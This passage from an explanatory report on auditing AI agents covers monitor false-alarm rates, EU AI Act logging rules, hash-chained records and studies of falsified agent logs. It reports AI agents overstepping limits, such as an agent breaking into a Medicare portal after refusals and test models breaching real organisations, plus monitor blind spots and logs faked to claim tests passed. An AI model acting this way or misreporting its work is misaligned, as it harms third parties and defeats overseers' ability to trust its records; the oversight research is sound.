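Nian and colleagues also ran their own scanner, Agent Audit, on six open-source agent projects, including the programming agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner, which analyses code without running it, reported 617 security findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without validating it. A refund tool with this weakness would pay any amount the model supplied unless another program checked the call first.

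The researchers call the result a lower bound on the problem, but scanners can report false weaknesses as well as miss real ones, and this one put only 134 of the 617 findings in its highest confidence tier. The findings are about security and don't directly measure how well the projects keep records. The researchers did not examine commercial platforms, so the findings provide little evidence about them.

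Monitoring products may not check an agent's actions before it takes them. If a shop's refund agent only reports to Agent 365, the shop would have to put that check in its own code or in a gateway.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the shop's agents carry out 10,000 steps a day and one of those steps is harmful. A check detects 95% of harmful steps and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. These sound like good figures, but they produce the following alerts each day:

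```
false alarms:     9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100
real alerts:          1 × 0.95 = 0.95
share that are real:  0.95 / 100.94 ≈ 0.9%
```

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If an employee needs three minutes for each, the shop spends about five hours a day to catch slightly less than one harmful step. The employee will also learn that alerts are almost always false and may start closing them unread. The shop would then catch fewer harmful steps than the detection rate suggests.

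Catching more harmful steps would hardly change this, since even a check that caught all of them would raise the share of real alerts to only about 1%. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 harmless steps.

The shop can raise the share of alerts that are real by checking fewer steps. If only 300 of the 10,000 steps move money or send something outside the company, and the harmful step is one of them, running the same check on just those 300 produces about three false alarms a day, and roughly a quarter of the alerts are real. However, the check would then miss harmful lookups, such as an agent reading a file it has no reason to open.

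False alarms matter more if the check blocks calls automatically. An unnecessary alert takes three minutes of an employee's time, while an unnecessary block may leave a customer without a refund. At the 1.2% rate in the Aegis test, 10,000 harmless calls a day would lead to 120 unnecessary blocks. Automatic blocking is safer when it is limited to narrow rules, such as one against refunds larger than the price of the order, and less certain cases go to a person.

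### From single steps to sequences

Suppose the 10,000 steps belong to 500 runs of 20 steps each. If a monitor judges each whole run once, with the same error rates as before, it produces about five false alarms a day, and about 16% of its alerts are real. The shop would have to test whether a monitor can achieve those error rates on whole runs.

Grouping the old step alerts by run achieves much less. With a 1% false-alarm rate per step, a harmless run of 20 steps has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent, so the employee would still have about 91 harmless runs to review each day. The improvement comes from judging the steps together, since an odd-looking step often makes sense next to the ones around it.

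A sequence of steps can also be harmful when each step looks acceptable. Suppose an agent splits the €480 refund for the espresso machine into two refunds of €240. Each is below the €250 limit, so a check on individual calls allows both. A check on the total refunded for the order would stop the second.

OpenAI gives the same reason for monitoring whole sequences rather than single actions. During limited internal use, its long-running model took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. Before restoring access, the company trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs and built a monitor that checks the whole run so far for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the steps and resume the work if it was a false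 alarm. A pause does less damage than ending the run, but it can still delay a customer's refund.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged those they missed to be of low severity. It gives no counts, false-alarm rate or reaction time, and it notes that the model did not necessarily repeat the same behaviour in a replay. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which suggests that false alarms were a practical problem. It has seen no serious circumvention since restoring access, but if it relies on the monitor to detect circumvention, it could overlook whatever the monitor misses.

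A monitor that waits until the end of a run has all the evidence, but by then the money is gone. If it instead judges the run again after every step, it can intervene in time, but it has 20 chances to raise a false alarm in a 20-step run.

A monitor that checks each run separately can also miss a problem spread across many runs. Version 3.3 would issue its 40 wrong refunds an hour in 40 separate conversations, and each conversation might look normal to a monitor without access to the shop's rules. An unusual number of refunds across all runs would be easier to detect.

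### How long discovery took in 2026

Nian and colleagues call the time between a violation and its discovery *audit detection latency*. Two incidents in 2026 allow a rough measurement. Both involved AI companies' internal agents, which lacked some of the safeguards on public products, so the delays may not be typical of agents on enterprise platforms.

| | OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Anthropic's earliest incident |
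|---|---|---|
| Action | 19 June | April |
| Company found it | By 12 August | By 24 July |
| Company notified those affected | 10 September | 27 July |
| From action to discovery | At most 54 days | 85 to 114 days |
| From discovery to notification | At least 29 days | At least 3 days |

#### The Medicare portal

Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, has a website for statistics on health care use, run by the agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs a breach of the site from emails and text messages that the government released in November. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending had failed to obtain non-public data from another Australian agency. Between 4am and 5am on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States), it broke into the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data.

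The defence minister said the portal held aggregated figures and no individual medical histories or claims (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while reviewing old runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI began the review after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The review covered billions of training and test runs, and OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. Information Age's timeline doesn't include the day someone first noticed the run or what drew attention to it.

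OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that it would have been better to share partial information. OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public, where staff found the message about 36 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

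Faster ingestion would have barely changed this timeline. Nobody at OpenAI identified the breach in the records for up to 54 days, and the company then knew about it for another 29 days without reporting it.

Services Australia had not found the breach either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent found a way in after the portal had repeatedly refused it. If the portal logged those refusals, the agency had a warning sign on the first day. Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its systems failed to detect the breach. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

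OpenAI said in the days around the inquiry's hearing that it was searching about 50 petabytes of old records with around 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The review now goes back to November 2025, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

#### Anthropic's review of its tests

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July also prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes what it found. Anthropic had been testing its models' hacking skills on simulated companies. It had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. In three incidents, models gained unauthorised access to real organisations'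 systems.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in total, six of which were involved in the incidents. The evidence had been in its transcripts since April. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, as would a more thorough review of transcripts or network logs.

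Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would have flagged about 1,400 harmless runs alongside the six. Anthropic may have been quick because it was looking specifically for a model that had reached the internet from an environment without internet access. That is easier to check than whether a run was harmful in general.

The three organisations' monitoring seems to have been no better than Services Australia's. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had detected the activity.

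One of the incidents also shows how much harm can occur before an automatic response. A model published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public library of code. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

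#### Real-time alarms at OpenAI

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he claimed this allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales state government about another hack within 48 hours.

That is far quicker than the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email. The alarm may not be the only reason, though, because OpenAI had also decided to notify organisations before it fully understood an incident. KBC's report doesn't give separate times for the alarm and the notification. For the shop, 48 hours would still be much too slow, since version 3.3 would have paid out €115,200 in wrong refunds by then.

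## How long records are kept and who may read them

OpenAI found the Medicare breach up to 54 days after it happened, so a 30-day retention period could have erased the evidence before anyone looked. European law sets a minimum retention period for some AI systems. For most enterprise agents, the vendor's default or the deployer's own policy determines how long records are kept.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

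The AI Act's logging duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act divides these duties between the deployer and the *provider*, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. The lifetime requirement applies to the system's ability to record and doesn't set how long logs must be kept.

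Article 12 requires specific log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from physical traits such as their faces. These systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article lists no specific fields for a hiring agent and doesn't mention prompts, tool arguments or approvals.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical system logs don't satisfy the article where people and AI work together, even if they contain inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions. Many serious failures, it argues, come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak human oversight. For example, a log of applicant rankings alone won't show that a manager accepted each one within two seconds. This is a fair reading of the article's purposes, but the article's wording doesn't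 require it. Lawmakers required logs to identify the human verifier for remote identification, so a provider could argue that they deliberately left this requirement out of the general rule.

Under Article 19, reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, providers must keep the automatically generated logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, gives deployers almost the same duty. Under both articles, financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

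Six months is therefore a minimum, and it will often be too short. French law, for example, gives a rejected job applicant five years to bring a discrimination claim. An employer that deletes its hiring agent's logs after six months could face a claim about a ranking it can no longer explain.

#### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed it:

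- to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include most high-risk enterprise agents
- to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, toys and lifts

Lawmakers delayed the dates mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates will apply even if the standards are late again. Plenty of guidance still gives the old date of 2 August 2026, including an article on deployers' evidence from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, which has the date in its title.

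A system already in use on the new date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Companies change their agents often, so an enterprise agent may not stay exempt for long, though it is debatable whether a new model or a rewritten prompt counts as a significant change.

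### Which enterprise agents are high-risk

Whether an agent is classed as high-risk depends on what it is used for, not on how much it can do by itself. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, employee monitoring, performance evaluation, promotion, task allocation and termination decisions among the high-risk uses. Legal 500 also lists assessing creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance.

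| Agent's task | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Rank job applicants | Yes |
| Recommend which employees to dismiss | Yes |
| Assess whether a customer can afford to pay in instalments | Yes |
| Refund a cracked espresso machine | No |
| Answer employees' questions about holiday rules | No |
| Summarise sales emails | No |

Some systems in the listed areas are also exempt, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts CVs to a single file format might qualify. Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discussion On Draft Guidelines* notes that the exemption does not cover profiling, so a system that builds profiles of applicants would remain high-risk.

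General-purpose platforms are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) start from the purpose the provider describes in its instructions, contracts and advertising. If a provider presents its product as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Terms of service that forbid using the product for recruitment wouldn't help a provider whose sales material shows it ranking candidates. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version won't bind courts.

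A deployer can also become a provider. If the shop tells its customer service agent to rank job applicants as well, this new purpose makes the agent high-risk, and the shop takes on the provider's duties.

### Logs "under their control"

The Act doesn't define when a log is under a company's control. At one extreme, an employer can store its hiring agent's traces in its own account, set the retention period and export them. Those logs are clearly under its control, even though they are on the vendor's computers. At the other, the vendor may keep internal records of its servers' activity that customers can neither see nor request, so the employer has no control over them.

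Control is difficult to assign when the employer can read a log on a dashboard but the vendor deletes it after 30 days. The employer could argue that the vendor controls the log because it sets the deletion date. A regulator could reply that the employer was able to export the log and chose not to. The regulator's argument seems stronger where export is a standard feature, and weaker where the employer would have to copy records off a screen one at a time.

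There may also be logs that nobody has to keep. If the employer builds the hiring agent itself on a vendor's platform, it is probably both provider and deployer, and the log-keeping duties of both roles cover only the logs it controls. If the vendor only supplies components, Article 19 doesn't cover the records in the vendor's private store. Under the Commission's draft, a vendor that promotes its platform for hiring might also count as a provider, but an employer can't rely on that.

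The contract can close this gap. Article 25(4) of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and the Omnibus makes breaches of this duty subject to fines. The hiring agent's contract should name the logs, the retention period, the export format and what happens to the records when the contract ends. The Omnibus also tasks the Commission with preparing guidelines on Article 26, and these may clarify what "control" means.

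According to IAPP, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The employer can check this by timing how long a colleague takes to find a five-month-old ranking.

#### ISO/IEC 24970

One of the missing technical standards is ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated as a draft in 2025. It sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, and is meant for use alongside a risk management process. It could fill in some of the detail that Article 12 leaves out.

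In the EU, following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. A vendor that advertises conformity with ISO/IEC 24970 should be able to name the edition it followed and show that citation. Otherwise the claim is useful technical information but gives customers no legal protection.

### Sector rules with longer periods

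Some industries had strict record-keeping rules long before AI agents. Under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, US broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients or for themselves, must keep communications about their business for at least three years and make them easily accessible for the first two. The storage system must either prevent changes or keep an audit trail from which the firm can re-create a changed or deleted original.

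An agent's message to a client about her account would presumably count as one of the firm's communications. It is less clear whether the rule also covers the prompts and tool calls that produced it. FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, names auditability as a risk of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report and suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. The report doesn't set a separate retention period for traces.

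In the US, HIPAA requires hospitals and insurers to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health data. They must keep required documentation for six years. HIPAA gives no explicit period for raw activity logs, so the six-year rule may not cover every lookup an agent makes. Keeping raw logs that long is the cautious choice, but it creates a large second store of health data to protect.

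### Platform defaults

Platform defaults are mostly shorter than these periods, and one product may have several.

| Record | Period |
|---|---|
| High-risk system logs under the AI Act | At least six months |
| US broker-dealers' business communications | At least three years |
| Documentation required by HIPAA | Six years |
| Microsoft Purview audit log, standard licence | 180 days |
| Microsoft Purview audit log, premium licence | One year for the main services |
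| Searches in Microsoft Defender | 30 days |
| Whole-session export from Salesforce Agentforce | 72 hours from the session's start |

Purview's standard retention period is one to four days short of six months, depending on the months involved, so a company using it for a high-risk agent would need to extend the period or export the logs. The premium licence's one-year default covers records from services such as Exchange and SharePoint, so the company should check which period applies to its agents' records.

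Analysts search Agent 365's individual tool calls in Defender, which keeps them for 30 days. An administrator who knows that the company keeps audit logs for a year might not realise that the detailed view of a payment, for example, disappears after a month. To keep it longer, the company has to copy the data to another store.

### A complaint after the log has expired

Suppose the shop deletes its agent's records after 180 days. On 7 March 2027, it deletes the records of the €480 espresso machine refund from 8 September 2026. On 20 April, the customer writes that the money never reached her because she had closed the card. She says she warned the agent about this in her first message.

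The payment company's ledger still shows refund RF-5519 for €480 to the original card. The shop can ask whether the bank returned the money, which may show where it went. It can't tell whether the customer gave the warning, because her message is gone. If she did, the shop also can't tell whether the agent left the warning out of the approval request or the supervisor saw it and approved the refund anyway. If the customer kept a copy of the chat, that copy is the only record of it, and the shop can't check it.

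The shop can afford to pay the €480 again and may decide to. But it doesn't know whether to fix the agent, the approval screen or the supervisor's training, so the same thing could happen to the next customer with a closed card.

The AI Act would not have required the shop to keep this record long enough, because the refund agent isn't high-risk, and even if it were, a six-month retention period would have ended on 8 March. The shop would have done better to base its retention period on how long disputes can arise. EU consumers have a legal guarantee of at least two years on new goods, so deleting logs after 180 days leaves about 18 months in which a customer can refer to a conversation the shop no longer has on record.

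If she had complained in January, the shop could have placed a *legal hold* on the run's records, which suspends deletion while a dispute is open. The hold would need to cover every copy, including the trace in the vendor's store and any export. A hold on the chat alone would preserve the customer's warning, but the record of the approval would still be deleted when its retention period ended.

### What a full record reveals

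The six records of the refund hold more than the shop needs to repay €480. The photo of the cracked machine may also show a prescription on the customer's kitchen counter. The customer may mention an illness or a divorce when she explains why she needs the money quickly. A badly written tool might put a password in its arguments, and the trace would store it where anyone with access could read it.

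The records also describe employees. They show how long supervisor E-17 took to approve the refund (about seven minutes) and how often she refused refunds over a year. A manager could use these records, which were made to check the agent, to judge her instead. If the shop built an AI system to score supervisors from these records, that system would probably be high-risk under the AI Act because it would evaluate workers' performance. The Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

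The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, requires the shop to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. The need to defend a possible legal claim can justify keeping some records, but the chance that records might be useful one day is a poor justification for keeping all of them.

### Ways to limit the record, and what they cost

*Data minimisation* means collecting only the information a task needs. The refund agent needs only the customer's order for an espresso machine, so its lookup can return that order instead of her whole purchase history. Anyone who later steals the log won't find her other purchases in it. But the lookup may leave out something the agent needs, or an investigator may want to know whether the customer had made similar claims before. The investigator can usually get her history from the order database, as long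 as nobody has changed it since.

*Redaction* removes or replaces sensitive text. Software can find card numbers by their format, but it may miss personal details such as "I live above the bakery" and may flag a long refund number as a card number. Redaction can also destroy evidence of an attack. If an attacker hides an instruction in an order note for the agent to email a customer's details to a stranger, a filter that removes email addresses will delete the stranger's address from the record.

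Replacing each name with a consistent code loses less information. An investigator can see that the same person made five claims without learning who she is, and an authorised colleague can look up the code if necessary. The company then has to protect the list that links codes to names and keep it as long as the records. If the system redacts records only when displaying them, investigators can recover the originals, but so can anyone who breaks into the storage system.

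The shop can also store content separately from metadata, as OpenTelemetry recommends for sensitive production systems. It might keep conversations for six months, and times, tools, approvals and identifiers for two years. For the April complaint, the shop would still know who approved the refund and when, but not what the customer wrote.

This works only if someone decides in advance which facts to keep in the store that lasts longer. The €480 and the refund number count as content by default, so the shop should copy both into separate metadata fields before the content expires. If the shop also keeps a hash of the customer's message, it can use the hash to check the message in her copy of the chat. The check needs the exact text, since changing even one space changes the hash.

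#### Who may read what

Access controls protect a record without removing anything from it. An engineer investigating slow payments needs times and errors, but not the customer's message. A support manager needs the conversations her own team handled. Reading the full content of any other run could require a written reason and a second person's approval.

That approval takes time. While version 3.3 of the refund agent was issuing wrong refunds at €2,400 an hour, a two-hour wait for access would have cost €4,800. Many companies therefore allow emergency access, where the investigator opens the record immediately and a colleague reviews the reason the next day. Emergency access requires a log of who read which record, and those readers shouldn't be able to edit the log.

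People outside the company may also have a right to see the records. Under the GDPR, the customer can ask for a copy of her personal data, which would normally include her messages. Deployers of high-risk systems must cooperate with the authorities. Under the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can also ask the market surveillance authority for documents kept under the AI Act, and that authority can request them from the provider or deployer. An employer should therefore assume that outsiders may read its hiring agent's logs.

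### Full capture or restraint

One argument for full capture is that nobody knows beforehand which sentence will matter. A remark such as "I closed that card" could easily have looked unimportant in September, but by April the shop needed to know whether the customer had made it. Some evidence, such as the exact text the model received, exists only during the run. A full record can also protect employees. For example, a supervisor accused of ignoring a warning can use it to show that the warning never appeared on the approval screen.

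The argument for shorter retention is that most runs are never disputed. Suppose the shop has 500 runs a day, one in 1,000 leads to a complaint, and a tenth of complaints arrive after six months. Keeping conversations for two years instead of six months would help with about 18 complaints a year, but the shop would hold about 274,000 more conversations at any time, all of which an intruder could steal. Customers and employees may also write less freely if they know the shop keeps their words for two years. Chan and colleagues raised a similar privacy concern in their 2024 proposal for activity logs.

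For the refund agent, the better compromise is to record the full content of every run and vary how long it is kept. The shop could keep conversations for two years if a refund needed human approval, and for six months otherwise. If ten runs a day need approval, the longer period adds about 5,500 stored conversations, compared with 274,000 if every conversation were kept for two years. However, the €60 refunds that version 3.3 issued by mistake needed no approval, so the shop would delete those conversations after six months.

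## How to tell whether a record is complete and true

A shop that keeps its refund records for two years may have to convince someone else that they are reliable. The customer's lawyer could suspect that an employee edited them after the complaint arrived, or that the platform originally recorded the refund wrongly. Cryptography is good at exposing later edits, but it can't show that a record was right when the software wrote it. To check that, the shop needs a second record of the same run.

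### The hash chain

A *hash function* produces hashes, the short fingerprints that Sharif's draft stores in place of prompts. SHA-256, a common choice for audit logs, always produces 32 bytes. Any change to the input changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

In a *hash chain*, the logging software calculates each new hash from the new record and the hash before it:

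```
h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))
```

H is the hash function, r(i) is record number i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. For the €480 refund, the software calculates h(1) from h(0) and the customer's message, h(2) from h(1) and the order lookup, and so on up to h(6). The last hash therefore depends on every character of all six records. To check the log, an auditor repeats the calculation from the start and compares each result with the stored hash.

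Suppose a manager changes the approver in record 4 from E-17 to E-23 to shift the blame for the refund. The auditor's h(4) no longer matches the stored h(4). If the manager also replaces the stored h(4), the mismatch moves to h(5), because the software calculated h(5) from the old h(4).

But if he then replaces h(5) and h(6), all the hashes match again, and an auditor who has only this log can't detect the rewrite. He can also delete records from the end. Without records 5 and 6, h(1) to h(4) still match, and the log makes it look as if the agent never paid the approved refund.

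### Timestamps and signatures

To detect a full rewrite or the deletion of the latest records, the auditor needs a recent hash that the manager couldn't change. A *timestamping authority* can supply one. The shop sends it h(6), and the authority returns a signed receipt with the hash and the time, without ever seeing the records. If the manager later rewrites the log, the six records no longer produce the h(6) on the receipt. If he deletes records 5 and 6, no hash in the log matches the receipt.

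A receipt protects only the records that existed when the authority issued it. If the shop requests one every midnight, the manager can rewrite an afternoon's refund until then. The shop should store the receipts separately from the log and request them on a fixed schedule. Otherwise, someone who can rewrite the log may be able to throw away a receipt that would expose the change, and nobody would notice it was missing.

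A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. If the platform vendor signs h(6), the shop's manager can't produce a valid signature for a rewritten log. The vendor would also find it hard to deny that the log came from its system. But the vendor can still sign a rewritten log itself, and a customer could expose this only if she, or someone she trusts, had kept the earlier signed hash.

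Nian and colleagues rank integrity protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The scale is useful for comparing products, but it measures only protection against later changes, so a harness that writes a false record and signs it still reaches the top level.

### Proving one record in a million

A hash chain is awkward when the shop has to prove that one record belongs to a large log. To connect record 5 to the latest hash in a chain of a million records, the auditor needs every record after record 5. Those records take time to check, and most concern other customers.

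A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With eight records, the software hashes each record, then each pair of hashes, then each pair of those results, until one hash remains, the *root*:

```
                    root
            ┌────────┴────────┐
          h(1–4)            h(5–8)
        ┌───┴───┐         ┌───┴───┐
     h(1–2)  h(3–4)    h(5–6)  h(7–8)
      ┌┴┐     ┌┴┐       ┌┴┐     ┌┴┐
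      1 2     3 4       5 6     7 8
```

To prove that record 5 is in the tree, the shop gives the auditor the record and three hashes: the hash of record 6, h(7–8) and h(1–4). The auditor hashes record 5 and combines the result with the hash of record 6 to get h(5–6). Combining that with h(7–8) gives h(5–8), and combining h(5–8) with h(1–4) gives the root. If this root matches one that the auditor already trusts, record 5 was in the tree when the software built it.

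Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof for a tree of a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The auditor never has to read the other customers' records.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine these methods in their Agent Flight Recorder, a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. It first converts each event into bytes using fixed rules for field order and number format. Ordinary JSON allows several ways to write the same data, so two faithful copies of a record could otherwise have different hashes. The recorder then adds the event to a hash chain.

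In the main tests, it sealed every 100 events in a Merkle tree. It links the roots of these trees in a second chain:

```
R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))
```

M(t) is the root of batch t, and R(t) is the value that the recorder publishes on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy and no single company can easily rewrite. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next published value no longer fits the one before it.

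Only hashes go on the blockchain. The hash chain holds a hash of each event's content, and the recorder can encrypt the content and store it separately. An operator can then give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. Storing the content separately should also let a company delete old conversations without breaking the chain.

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions and checked which layer exposed the change.

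| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Write a different version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions at only one of the ten positions, the last event, because no later hash depends on it. A complete alternative log passed every internal check and could be detected only by comparing it with the published roots. These results mostly confirm what the mathematics predicts, and they are weak evidence of how well the recorder would resist a skilled attacker in a real company.

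The overhead measurements are more informative. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging. Events that closed a batch took much longer, up to about 30 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, because the recorder had to sign a blockchain transaction. Storage grew from 272 to 512 bytes per event. The researchers used transactions on a test network to estimate that publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network.

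The researchers also planted failures in simulated runs to test how easily an investigator could find the relevant events. A text search of the plain log for guardrail decisions returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. A search of the recorder's structured fields returned only the relevant entry. Plain logging is a weak comparison, though, since most enterprise platforms already store structured fields.

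Bindschaedler and colleagues think internal audits don't need a blockchain, because a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. If two companies have agreed on an auditor in advance, a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. A shop can name such an authority in its contract with the platform vendor, so it would rarely need a blockchain. The case for a blockchain is stronger when the companies in dispute had no earlier agreement, for example when one company's agent asked another's to do something harmful.

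### Unchanged but wrong

None of these methods tests whether E-17 approved the refund. If the approval system wrote the wrong name into record 4, the hash chain still verifies with the wrong name in it. If the harness never wrote record 3, the chain links record 2 directly to the approval and shows no gap. A hash chain over Microsoft's audit log would also have verified while Copilot was leaving out file names.

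Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their recorder can't detect an action that bypassed it or an event that someone suppressed before it entered the chain. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) propose hash-chained records for every point where a harness moves information, such as when it shortens a long conversation or saves something to memory. They assume that an attacker can't modify the harness, and they don't consider operators who can rewrite the log store. These assumptions are reasonable for tracing how a malicious web page misled an agent, but they don't help a customer who suspects the platform itself.

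In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this limit. They gave aider, an open-source coding agent, a hash chain over its own record, then modified the agent to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out one of the model's replies. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, with the claim that every test had passed. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check.

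Records can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with the software. SWE-agent, another open-source coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the refusal. It also refuses replies in which a call includes an argument it doesn't accept, and again saves neither the reply nor the refusal. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the records of 19 lacked tool calls that the model had made. Of 412 calls, 37 were missing.

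Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered records from five agents and found 33 (9%) that would mislead a reader. Of those, 31 came from the way SWE-agent keeps its records. A reader had no way to pick out the 33 because each one looked complete.

#### Sixteen frameworks

The researchers also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenHands, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Only three kept an append-only log, and in each case the framework itself wrote the log. One of those logs had a checksum, which the framework also calculated.

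A language model examined the frameworks and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the other. Human reviewers checked the method only on other properties, where they agreed with 26 of 33 verdicts (79%), just below the 80% minimum the researchers had set. The finding that no framework had such a record is still plausible, because two models searched independently and neither found one. The finding covers coding frameworks with public source code, so it doesn't show what Salesforce or Microsoft does inside its own systems.

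#### Can a careful reader tell?

Even when a record contains no proof of its accuracy, an expert might notice that something is wrong. Dai and colleagues tested this with three language models and a panel of people. Five coding agents had worked on 14 short programming tasks, producing 140 records. The readers, both models and people, had to name the fault the agent was working on, quote evidence and judge whether anyone had altered the record. They also received the output of the failing test and the final changes to the code, two files that the harness hadn't written.

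| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | DeepSeek V4 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault | 91% of runs | 74% | 81% | 11 of 14 tasks |
| Evidence the reader called corroborated | 87% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Evidence actually corroborated | 69% | 41% | 48% | – |
| Altered records called altered | 49% | 85% | 49% | 37% |
| Unaltered records called altered | 5% | 42% | 20% | 10% |

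"Corroborated" means that a quotation came from something other than the agent's own words. The researchers used fixed rules to trace each quotation to its writer. All three models overrated their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. The true overestimate is probably larger, because the rules counted tool output as corroboration even though the harness had recorded it. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from the two files that the harness hadn't written.

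The models were good at finding the fault, but the two outside files helped them a lot. Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 64% of runs when it had only those files.

The models were much worse at detecting altered records. Claude Sonnet 5 caught about half of the alterations with few false alarms. Gemini caught 85%, but it also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered records, so an auditor could learn little from its verdict. The researchers had refined the alterations until a model comparing the two versions side by side did little better than chance, so cruder edits might be easier to spot.

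Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek also couldn't reliably tell when a reply was missing. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Both did well on the invented claim about the tests, probably because the record contained no test output to support it.

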